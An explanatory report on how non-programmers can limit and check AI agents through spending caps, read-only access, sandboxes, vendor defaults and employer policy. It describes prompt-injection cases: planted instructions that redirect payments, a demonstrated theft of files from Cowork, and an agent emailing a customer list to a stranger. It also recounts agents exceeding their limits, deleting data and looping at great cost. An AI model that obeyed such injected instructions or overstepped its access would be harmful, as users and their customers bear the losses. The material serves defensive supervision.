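In Yan's experiment, many people approved a $25 lounge pass and $12 travel insurance on top of the $35 airport ride that the task required. A virtual card that worked only with the ride company would have paid for the ride and declined both extras. A general card with a $40 limit would have declined the extras only if the agent booked the ride first. If the agent bought the lounge pass first, the card would have declined the ride. Neither card would have stopped the agent from booking a ride to the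 wrong airport.

Payment systems for agents can also use signed mandates. The user approves specific terms, such as "up to $40, to this ride company, today", and her device digitally signs them with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. The payment company compares each purchase with the signed terms. If a planted instruction leads the agent to pay somebody else, the payment doesn't match the mandate and the company can refuse it.

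The signature shows that she approved the terms, but she may have approved them without thinking. Broad terms also leave much of the decision to the agent. If the mandate is for "a hotel under $300", a planted instruction could still steer the agent to a bad hotel for $299.

### Limits on steps, time and actions

A runaway task can be measured in steps as well as money. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company Mandiant. A financial firm's accounting agent found a damaged record and kept trying to correct it. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. A limit of a few hundred steps would have ended the loop whatever each call cost, without waiting for billing data.

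A step limit also caps model usage, since the cost depends on the number of turns. A time limit works well for services that charge by the hour, but only if something also shuts those services down. If the agent on DN42 had stopped after ten minutes, its five rented machines could have kept running and costing money.

The owner could also limit how many times the agent may take a particular kind of action. In the December log, the agent sent six reminders and then emailed the customer list to J. Marsh. A limit of six emails would have blocked the message to Marsh, but only because it came last. If the agent had sent it first, the list would have gone out and one late payer would not have received a reminder.

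If her harness doesn't offer these limits, she can give the agent smaller jobs, such as twenty invoices at a time in a folder that contains only those twenty. This limits how many invoices one bad session can damage. A step limit can't guarantee that, because one step can run a script that changes thousands of files, as Craig's agent did.

### Harm that costs almost nothing

A spending cap doesn't prevent harmful actions that cost little. At the example prices, one more turn at the end of a 100-turn session costs about seven cents with caching, not counting the model's output. An agent can send a customer list to a stranger for roughly that much. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS didn't require a purchase either. A cap low enough to prevent either action would also stop the agent from writing the first reminder.

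## Can setting limits and checking results replace programming skill?

A spending cap protects programmers and non-programmers equally well, and either can set one on a web page. The same is true of giving the agent a copy of a folder or a mailbox connection that can't send. Programming skill matters more when a limit is missing or has failed, because a programmer may be able to foresee what an action will do, read the command behind it, find out why something broke and fix it. Limits and checks replace some of these skills much better than others.

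### Four skills and their substitutes

| What a programmer can do | Setting that helps | Check that helps | What still takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee what an action will change | Access to a copy only | Comparing the copy with the original | Actions with effects outside the copy, such as payments |
| Read a command before it runs | Terminal commands turned off | Counting and opening files afterwards | Tasks that depend on commands or scripts |
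| Find the cause of a failure | None | Repeating the task on smaller batches | Faults that come and go, or that involve several programs |
| Restore a working state | Automatic backups out of the agent's reach | A practice restore | Linked systems, such as a website and its database |

Foresight is the easiest of these to do without, because a limit works whether or not anyone predicted the accident. If the agent can reach only a copy of the invoices, a bad command can damage only the copy. Programmers also fail to predict some accidents. Craig had his agent work in a test copy and didn't foresee that links inside it led to his live files.

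Professionals also rely on limits. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 81.3% were more willing to grant one if its scope was clearly bounded. One interviewee keeps backups and prefers to do any necessary deletions personally. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, found that their oversight begins while they configure the agent and plan the work. An operator who starts by limiting the agent's access to folders and the mailbox is doing what many programmers do, though programmers can also inspect the code later.

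The ability to read commands is harder to replace, but it may protect people less than it seems to. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the agent is sorting invoices, the operator can turn off its ability to run commands. If the task needs commands, she can ask a second model what a command does. The model may explain the command's wording correctly but still get its effect wrong, because the same command can delete different files in different folders. To check the effect, she has to run the command on a copy of the files or ask someone who can read the scripts involved.

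No setting identifies the cause of a failure, and a count can show that an invoice is missing but not why. The operator can still narrow down the cause without reading code. Suppose the agent fails every time on the folder of eighty invoices. She runs it on a fresh copy of forty. If that run fails, the faulty file is among those forty, and if it works, the faulty file is in the other half. Each round halves the number of files that could be at fault, so seven rounds are enough to find one bad file, since 2⁷ = 128 is more than 80. Programmers use this method too and call it bisection. It works only if a single file causes the failure every time. An agent may fail on one run and succeed on the next with identical files, and then she can't rely on the results.

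Anybody can restore documents from a backup, but restoring a system that people are still using takes more knowledge. If a bookkeeper returns an accounting package to Monday's state, he also erases Tuesday's genuine entries, and somebody has to know which ones to put back.

### Building without being able to repair

Long before AI agents, researchers studied end-user programming, in which people without training as programmers write instructions for a computer to get their own work done. Spreadsheet formulas and home-automation rules, for example, can go wrong without any error message. If a formula adds up rows 2 to 81 and somebody types another invoice into row 82, the total leaves out that invoice but still looks believable. A rule that turns the heating off when the owner's phone leaves the house also turns it off when a guest is still there. Someone could find the spreadsheet mistake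 by reading the formula, or by comparing the total with another record, which takes no programming.

AI tools let people build much more than they can repair. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 162 people who "vibe code", meaning they describe a program in plain language and judge the result mainly by running it. The respondents were split evenly among non-developers (people with no formal programming training or professional experience), novices and professionals.

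All three groups held similar views of AI-written code, including that it is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. When the code failed, however, non-developers were more likely than professionals to send the problem back to the AI instead of looking for the fault, and more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers.

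These differences were modest, and the survey relied on what people said they do. Most respondents used ChatGPT, so many may never have given an agent access to their files. Respondents also did not always classify their experience consistently. Of 96 people who answered the experience question twice, about four weeks apart, 25 chose a different group the second time.

When Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how people used the tools and how much code they wrote without them, group membership no longer predicted these habits. People who had used the tools longer sent fewer problems back to the AI, but only those who wrote more code without AI also checked more often. That is discouraging for non-developers, 46.3% of whom never code without it.

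*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), the same team's earlier review of 101 sources, calls people who can build software but can't debug it "vulnerable developers." *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an extreme case from a study of livestreamed sessions, in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI.

Working with an agent doesn't seem to teach programming either. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web. Some had an agent that edited their code, while others had a chatbot that only gave general help with syntax. Everyone then extended their program without the agent. Agent users did better on this second task, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for how well people had done on the first. Their lead came from starting with a better program, and they didn't understand it any better.

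Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions is more encouraging, at least about getting work done. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success in 34% and people in other occupations in 29%. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. When Claude rated the user a novice at the task, 15% of sessions reached verified success, compared with 28% to 33% from intermediate level upwards. A person can be an expert at the task without being a programmer. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it mishandles at month-end.

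When a session ran into trouble, experts also reached verified success more often, 15% of the time compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify and who corrected whom, so a high expertise rating may partly reflect good supervision.

These findings are compatible because Fawzy and colleagues asked about code, which most non-developers can't judge, while Anthropic measured whether people reached goals they had set themselves. The owner is an expert on her invoices but a novice with the software that handles them. She'll notice a wrong balance, but she probably can't do much about an expired certificate error.

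### Checks that need no code

A check is most useful when the operator compares the agent's work with something the agent didn't produce. Suppose the accounting package shows eighty invoices totaling $64,200, and the bank statement shows that customers have paid $55,900 of that. The owner asks the agent to list every invoice with its amount and folder, then totals each folder in a spreadsheet. The "Paid" folder should come to $55,900 and the "Overdue" folder to $8,300. If the agent has overwritten a $650 overdue invoice with another of the same name, the list will have only 79 invoices and the overdue total will be $7,650.

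If the agent has swapped a paid and an unpaid invoice for the same amount, the totals will still match. She can catch the swap by checking the agent's list against her own list of late payers, which she can also use to check the drafts' recipients. She still has to open a few files to see whether the agent's list describes them correctly.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should themselves provide such help with checking and tailor it to the task and the user, because the usual code tests may not suit the user's expertise. One of its examples is a short summary of a data task that includes how the agent handled missing values.

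Knowing what to test can matter as much as reading code. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capitalization mattered, tried it, and saw the program fail. Others had the agent write tests and ran them, which helps only if the person understands what the tests cover. Good checking also took time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

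Some agent actions leave no change for the owner to find by comparing before and after. If an agent has sent a password to a stranger, the file that held it looks the same as before, and the account works normally until somebody uses the password. A log may record the transfer, but the lack of an entry doesn't prove that none happened. A worried owner can change the password anyway.

Delayed effects are also hard to see. Suppose the agent leaves a script to "keep the folder tidy" that deletes anything older than ninety days. On the day of the run, every count and total is correct. The first invoice disappears weeks later, and by the time the owner looks for it, her backup service may have discarded the last copy. A programmer who thought to open the script could find the ninety-day rule. The owner is better off forbidding scripts and scheduled jobs, or paying someone to read them.

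Most agent actions are easier to correct. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls as irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. Sending such emails was half of the invoice task as the owner first phrased it.

### Practice and training

Anthropic also examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

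That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the data don't show whether the interruptions prevented any harm. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up early. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which a non-developer often couldn't do. The next most common (17%) was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a non-developer could more easily act on.

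Few operators will get this much practice anyway. Someone who runs the invoice task once a month needs more than four years to reach 50 sessions and more than 60 years to reach 750.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents did not fix measurably more hidden defects than people who rarely delegated. Python skill did make a difference, and the intermediate group fixed 39.1% of the defects, which put it between the beginners and the advanced programmers. Participants improved after seeing their earlier results, which is perhaps the best sign that training could work, but all of them already knew some Python.

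Trials of training have mostly measured what people say about themselves. Li and colleagues used their simulated attacks to train users, and over 90% of those who perceived the risks said they had become more cautious. Such answers may be unreliable, because 75.3% of participants in the same study felt confident beforehand that they could perceive AI risks, but only 2.7% correctly identified an attack.

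*TrainShield* (2026) tested a tool that gives short security lessons when a risky event occurs. Its users included people in non-technical jobs, who tried it for about two weeks and then filled in a questionnaire. The trial had no comparison group, and it covered general computer security, not the supervision of agents.

No published study seems to have trained non-developers to set limits and check results, then compared them with programmers on the same agent tasks. Fawzy and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had systematically compared vibe coding across their three groups, and their own study covers reported habits rather than damage. A useful trial would give programmers, trained non-developers and untrained non-developers the same folder and mailbox, plant the same faults, and count lost files and wrong emails as well as finished tasks. For now, the argument for limits rests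 mainly on how they work, which an operator can test herself.

### A separate account that could read everything

McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* was written by a man who builds and runs business operations and says he is no security expert. He installed OpenClaw on a dedicated Mac Mini and gave it its own user account without administrator rights, so that a bad instruction couldn't reach his personal files. He then ran OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which found only that the firewall was off.

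He also tested the limit himself. He switched to the agent's account and was able to list the files in his home folder. The account could read his documents, downloads and OneDrive files. The audit had missed this because it checks only OpenClaw's settings, and the gap was in the computer's file permissions. He closed it with one command that made his home folder private to his account. He tells readers to confirm the fix by trying again from the agent's account. He never learned the cause, which may have been OneDrive or a quirk of his setup.

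This is one person's report about one computer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, it gives operators a reason to try to get past a limit after setting it. They can do this without programming, for example by logging in as the agent and double-clicking a private folder.

Permission rules can fail in a similar way. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's allowlists can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, with complicated rules about which takes priority. A user can easily write a policy that doesn't do what she meant. An audit may miss the mistake because it can't compare the policy with her intentions.

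*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that OpenClaw users decided once, at installation, what the agent could access, and that the useful runs they described took place within limits they had already set. This gives some support for setting limits first, although people who post about their successes may be more careful than most.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) argues that people without technical training can reduce the risks through simple steps. The paper also explains seven risks and offers a skill that automates important security settings. Its listed contributions do not include a trial of how well users apply the steps or the skill.

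Their skill would spare people some error-prone work, but installing any skill means trusting code that most users can't inspect. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 skill submissions in which three security scanners rarely agreed. For over 80% of the flagged skills, only one of the three raised a warning, so a skill that passes one scan may still be dangerous. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), which analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw, advises users to restrict permissions, isolate the program and limit its credentials. Users who do this still have to check whether these measures work.

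### A bookkeeper's invoice agent

Suppose the owner's bookkeeper, who doesn't program, takes over the monthly run. He uses a hosted agent that charges by usage, and sets it up like this:

1. He copies the invoices and the bank statement to a new folder, checks it for links to other folders, and connects only that folder. He writes down that it holds 80 invoices worth $64,200.
2. He connects the billing mailbox with permission to read mail and write drafts, but not to send. He turns off web access and terminal commands.
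3. A trial run costs $1.20, so he sets a hard cap of $4 a month and turns off automatic top-ups.
4. After each run, he saves the session transcript in a dated folder that the agent can't open.

Before the first real run, he tests the set-up on a spare copy, starting with whether the agent can open a forbidden file. In his Documents folder, which is outside the connected one, he saves a text file containing only the word "marmalade", and he asks the agent to open it and tell him the word. If the agent answers "marmalade", the limit has failed. If it declines, he reads the transcript to find out why. If the transcript shows that the harness refused a tool call, that is good evidence that the limit works.

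If the model declined without trying, he has learned only how the model behaved that time. Even ten refusals in a row would be weak evidence. A model that gave in 26% of the time would still refuse ten times running in about one series out of twenty:

(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

He therefore asks again, tells the agent it has his permission, and asks it to try every tool it has.

To trigger the cap, he sets it 50 cents above what the account has spent that month and starts the ordinary task, which the agent should stop partway through. If the provider accepts only whole dollars, he gives the agent a longer job. A day or two later he compares the bill with the cap. He also learns what a half-finished job looks like, with some invoices sorted and perhaps two drafts written. He deletes the drafts, discards the copy and resets the cap to $4.

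He needs a colleague for the restore test. Before another practice run, she changes the amount on one copied invoice, deletes a second, and keeps a note of both. He runs the agent and makes his usual checks. He should notice the missing invoice from the count. He looks for the altered one by comparing the agent's list with the accounting package line by line. He then restores both files from the backup to a spare folder and checks them against her note. If he missed either change, he can improve his checks before relying on them for real invoices.

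Finally, he practises revoking access during a run. He asks the agent to open and summarise twenty old emails one at a time. While it works, he uses his phone to remove the agent from the mail service's list of connected apps. The agent may finish summarising an email it has already opened, but it shouldn't be able to open another. If summaries keep coming, the agent either fetched the emails in advance or has another way to access the mailbox, and he should be able to tell which from the transcript. When he reconnects the mailbox, he again lets the agent only read emails and write drafts.

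The tests might take an afternoon. He should repeat the relevant ones when the product changes or he adds a connector.

### When he needs a specialist

If a test fails, the bookkeeper can often take away the agent's access instead of repairing the limit. For example, if the agent can read the file in Documents, he can move the job to a computer that holds nothing private. If the agent has to stay on the same computer as the private files, the bookkeeper needs a specialist to find out what went wrong. He could paste in the command that worked on the Mac Mini, but he wouldn't know whether it suited his own computer.

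He would also need help to run a self-hosted agent safely. One user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* complained that OpenClaw's default settings gave anyone who found the computer's internet address full access to the agent's control page. The bookkeeper can't easily test that from his own desk.

He should also involve a specialist before the agent makes payments, leaves a script running or writes directly to the accounting package. A wrong entry there can carry over into a tax return and next month's balances, so restoring one file won't undo it. If he can't get that help, he can have the agent list the entries, then check the total against the bank statement and enter them himself.

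## What should vendors and employers take off the operator's hands?

The bookkeeper's tests take an afternoon, and many people who run agents will never do them. A vendor can build a protection once for all its customers, and an employer can do the same for its staff. In January 2026, Anthropic and its critics began arguing about how much of this work a vendor may leave to the user.

### Who should notice an attack?

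When Anthropic released Cowork, its help page gave users four main tips. Three were about limiting access, such as keeping financial documents and other sensitive files away from the agent. The fourth was to monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison (2026) called it unfair to ask this of people who don't program in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, published the same day. PromptArmor agreed when it published its file-theft demonstration, and added that Anthropic was warning people about sensitive files while encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops.

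The critics' best argument is that users may have no real chance to stop an attack. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the agent never asked for approval, so even a very careful user could not have refused it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, very few people recognised an attack. A vendor can block a method of attack for all users at once. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began changing Cowork's virtual machine, which users could not have done themselves.

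Anthropic can reply that it doesn't know what the small firm's owner wants, which of her folders holds the payroll, or that J. Marsh isn't a customer. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* notes that the launch announcement stressed the user's choice of folders and connectors. Users can also answer some of the questions in Anthropic's monitoring advice without knowing anything about attacks, such as whether the agent is opening files they never mentioned. No vendor can promise to stop every injection, and Willison credits Anthropic for admitting this.

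Only the operator can say which files and recipients belong to the task. The vendor should be responsible for recognising hostile instructions and blocking their effects, because it sees the attacks and controls the software.

The advice about sensitive files is harder to defend. Many people use Cowork to reconcile spreadsheets, which they can hardly do without financial documents. If the owner followed the advice literally, she couldn't run the invoice task. She needs protections that still work when the folder contains a bank statement.

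### What Anthropic changed in its guidance

Anthropic has rewritten the help page several times. The table compares Anthropic's version of 10 February with Anthropic's version of late November.

| | February 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections listed | Training the model to refuse planted instructions; scanning incoming content | The same two, plus an isolated environment, action screening in Auto mode, a prompt before permanent deletion, and a prompt before the agent uses each app on the screen |
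| Advice to users | Five points | Ten points, including when to approve actions manually and what not to schedule |
| What users answer for | Messages, purchases, changed data, and other websites' terms | The same, plus scheduled tasks and actions on the user's screen |

The protections have improved less than the longer list suggests. Willison found in January that Cowork already ran in a virtual machine, so the isolation Anthropic now lists isn't new. Anthropic also still includes the tip about suspicious actions. But some of the new advice is much easier to follow. Anthropic now recommends manual approval whenever a mistake would be hard to undo, and tells users not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or buy things. By that standard, the owner shouldn't schedule her monthly run, because it reads a bank statement and customers' debts.

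In early November, Anthropic still told users that the agent "always asks before permanently deleting files, in any mode". Later that month, it corrected this promise to say that the protection doesn't cover computer use. It also added that Auto mode doesn't screen most connector tools set to "Always allow".

These corrections help people who reread the page. Dartmouth, which last updated its guidance in August, still tells staff and students that Anthropic always requires permission before permanent deletion. A vendor could prevent much of this confusion by stating the exception next to the switch that turns on computer use.

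### Why the default matters more than the menu

A protective setting helps only people who find it, understand it and leave it on, while a default also covers everyone else. Vonk (2026) makes this point in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*. He turned on auto mode in June knowing what it did, and would have blamed himself if it had gone wrong. Since August, people have been getting the same mode by default, without having thought about it.

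Willison praised Anthropic's Cowork for setting up a file sandbox for people who don't know the term. In Claude Code, also from Anthropic, the user has to switch the sandbox on, which someone who has never heard of a sandbox is unlikely to do.

A strict default can also fail because people turn it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Without automatic review, these users would often have run the agent with no review at all.

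### The change of August 2026

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the reviewing model, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

Some design details matter as much as the default. Auto mode ignores a user's standing rules if they are broad enough to let almost any command run. And according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies an action if the company's server should review it but returns no verdict, which engineers call failing closed. The user loses some time, but a technical fault doesn't let an unchecked command through.

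By mid-November, Anthropic had extended the default to Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan, including those that companies buy through cloud providers. Organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still start in Manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, starting the following week. Anthropic already lists it as the default in the browser extension's Cowork panel.

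That step extended the change to people like the owner. The evidence behind the change came from programmers' work, and Anthropic notes that its figures apply specifically to Claude Code. Those figures don't show whether the reviewer is equally good at judging a reminder addressed to the wrong customer.

Hightower (2026) supports the change, arguing that a model's check is safer because a developer looking at eight lines of apparent noise is mostly guessing. He also warns that most teams haven't adjusted the rest of their set-up to depend on that check. Vorwerck (2026), writing on Anthropic's behalf in *Running auto mode in production*, adds that nobody can keep approving commands when sessions last for hours or run side by side.

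Security Arsenal's *Claude Code Auto Mode Now Default* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling the change a material reduction in human control, which it considers the main safeguard against prompt injection and accidental destruction. The loss would be serious if people used that control well, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment mostly didn't.

Willison's objection is harder to answer. In March he wrote that he was unconvinced by injection defences that rely on AI, because a model can block an attack once and let it through later. He wanted a robust sandbox by default. Anthropic could offer Claude Code users both an AI-based defence and a default sandbox, and it probably should for people who will never open the settings.

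Non-developers have two more reasons for caution. Auto mode in Claude Code prompts the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so if the owner forgets to define "late", the agent is less likely to ask her what it means. And a reviewer that looks for destructive commands may not block an ordinary email. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that the health company Garner Health added its own rule blocking messages to other people because the reviewer didn't cover them by default.

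### Defaults in other products

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. When Michael and Roesner tried it, users answered the prompts themselves unless they turned on automatic review. But Codex also limits network access by default, according to a March post on a personal blog (Flowhat, 2026). The limit gives some protection even to someone who approves every prompt without reading it, until she approves a request to go outside the sandbox.

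ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompts the operator for each action, which is tolerable for a few actions but tiresome for eighty invoices. OpenClaw leaves the most to its operator, who has to set up any isolation and protect the control page.

For someone who keeps the default settings, Cowork looks the most protective of these because it combines isolation with automatic review, despite the gaps in its network limits. An operator comparing products should ask what a new account permits by default, since she can learn little about that from a long list of optional controls.

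Vendors can also add protections that customers don't have to choose. Railway's 48-hour undo period for deleted storage is a good model because customers need it most after accidents they didn't foresee.

### What an employer can do

An operator can remove her own limits when they get in her way, but an employer can set limits that she can't remove. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, separates written instructions from three layers that software enforces (permission rules, sandboxes and the operating system's own isolation). He writes that an organisation that puts its standards in an instruction file has only "documented an intention". He places managed policy, the settings that an administrator imposes, above all of these because it is the only one that a user can't unset.

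In Claude Code, administrators can choose the mode in which sessions start or turn off auto mode. Before a version released around the end of August, running sessions stayed in auto mode even after an administrator turned it off. Now they leave auto mode when they receive the new setting. Employers should test any such switch on a running session, since that is when somebody will need it.

An employer can also approve connectors centrally, so that a qualified person checks each one before the staff uses it. PromptArmor, which sells advice of this kind, suggests three levels of restriction for Cowork, all of which let the agent work in a local folder and search the web. The strictest forbids connectors, plugins and network access from the sandbox. The bookkeeper could still have the agent sort copies of the invoices at that level, but it couldn't draft reminders in the billing mailbox. The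 middle level allows some connectors, so his employer might approve only that mailbox. Gusto, a payroll company, sends its connector traffic through a program that inspects it before auto mode reviews the action, according to Hyrax.

The bookkeeper probably can't create a new user in the firm's accounting package, so if he acts alone, the agent will use his login. His employer can give the agent a separate account with less access and collect logs where he can't delete them.

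Somebody also has to be able to cut the agent off. The last decision on Soldani's list for managers is who is accountable when an agent acts. That person needs administrator access to the agent, the mail service and the accounting package, and a deputy to cover holidays. A quick response can stop a run of wrong emails or shut out somebody with a stolen token, though no one could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS. In a firm of two, the owner and the bookkeeper can each learn how to revoke the agent's access.

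### Two universities

Syracuse University disabled Cowork for everyone in its Claude organisation in February 2026. Besides the missing central logs, it objected that administrators could only turn Cowork on or off for the whole university, not for individual departments or roles, and couldn't manage the plugins that people installed. The university also thought that users might not understand how much access they were granting, so someone could connect a folder of student records by mistake.

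Syracuse still offered Claude Code to developers who bought a premium seat, because its audit systems covered that product. Claude Code can damage files just as Cowork can, so the university was deciding based on whether it could supervise and investigate the use of each tool. Its page describes its position as of February, before Anthropic added the central transcripts.

Dartmouth allowed Cowork and in August published seven practices for its users. They include connecting only the folders a task needs, using manual approval for anything hard to undo, and reviewing scheduled tasks after each run. Dartmouth also tells users to check how sensitive their data is and, where appropriate, to consult their managers and the data's owner. In the last practice, it reminds them that they are responsible for whatever the agent does.

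Syracuse's ban protects people who would never read a guidance page, but it also blocks harmless uses, and some staff may turn to personal accounts that the university can't see. Dartmouth's list is sensible but relies on habits that people often fail to keep. Either university could do better by allowing Cowork with a fixed set of connectors, manual approval before it sends anything, and no access to regulated data. That depends on the vendor offering controls that can be applied to individual groups of users, which Syracuse said it lacked.

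### Legal duties and official standards

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether a person should get credit. An employer that uses one has to assign trained people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An agent that sorts invoices wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but the same agent probably would if its owner had it rank job applicants.

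These duties don't apply yet in December 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported that month. Employers have practical work to do before then, such as keeping another copy of the log if an employee can erase a session by deleting a chat.

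The Act as passed in 2024 also required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, whatever the level of risk. The European Commission proposed softening this duty in its draft of the Omnibus, so an employer should check the amended text before relying on older summaries.

Guidance is less settled on how an agent should identify itself and what it may be authorised to do. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security needs most. Permission frameworks for agents, detailed enough for an organisation to govern by policy, came third in importance. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Still, the ranking suggests that those leaders consider existing frameworks inadequate.

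Employers can borrow from general standards in the meantime. Soldani matches Claude Code's controls to seventeen outside frameworks, including the AI Act and the zero trust guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Zero trust means checking each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. That principle would have helped at PocketOS, but a small firm would still have to decide which permissions its invoice agent should have.

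### Who pays for the mistake?

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf". A help page can't cancel users' legal rights, but if the agent sends the owner's customer list to a stranger, she should still expect her customers to complain to her first and hold her firm responsible, whatever she can later recover from a vendor.

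In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but it may not cover a wrong payment made by an AI agent. It generally doesn't protect someone who gave another person the means to use her account, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. How this rule applies to an agent is unclear, but a bank might argue that the owner authorised the payment when she handed over her login. Regulation E also doesn't cover business accounts, so the owner should ask her bank about agent payments before she allows any.

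A new EU directive on product liability lets people claim for destroyed data, such as deleted files, but only if they don't use the data professionally. Family photos could qualify, but the owner's invoices would not. The directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant also has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. That could be difficult if the owner approved the deletion, or if the only record of the session is the agent's own summary.

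The bookkeeper worries instead that his employer will blame him. They can settle this before the first run by writing down the approved set-up, the checks he has to make, and a commitment that the firm will bear the loss if he follows both.
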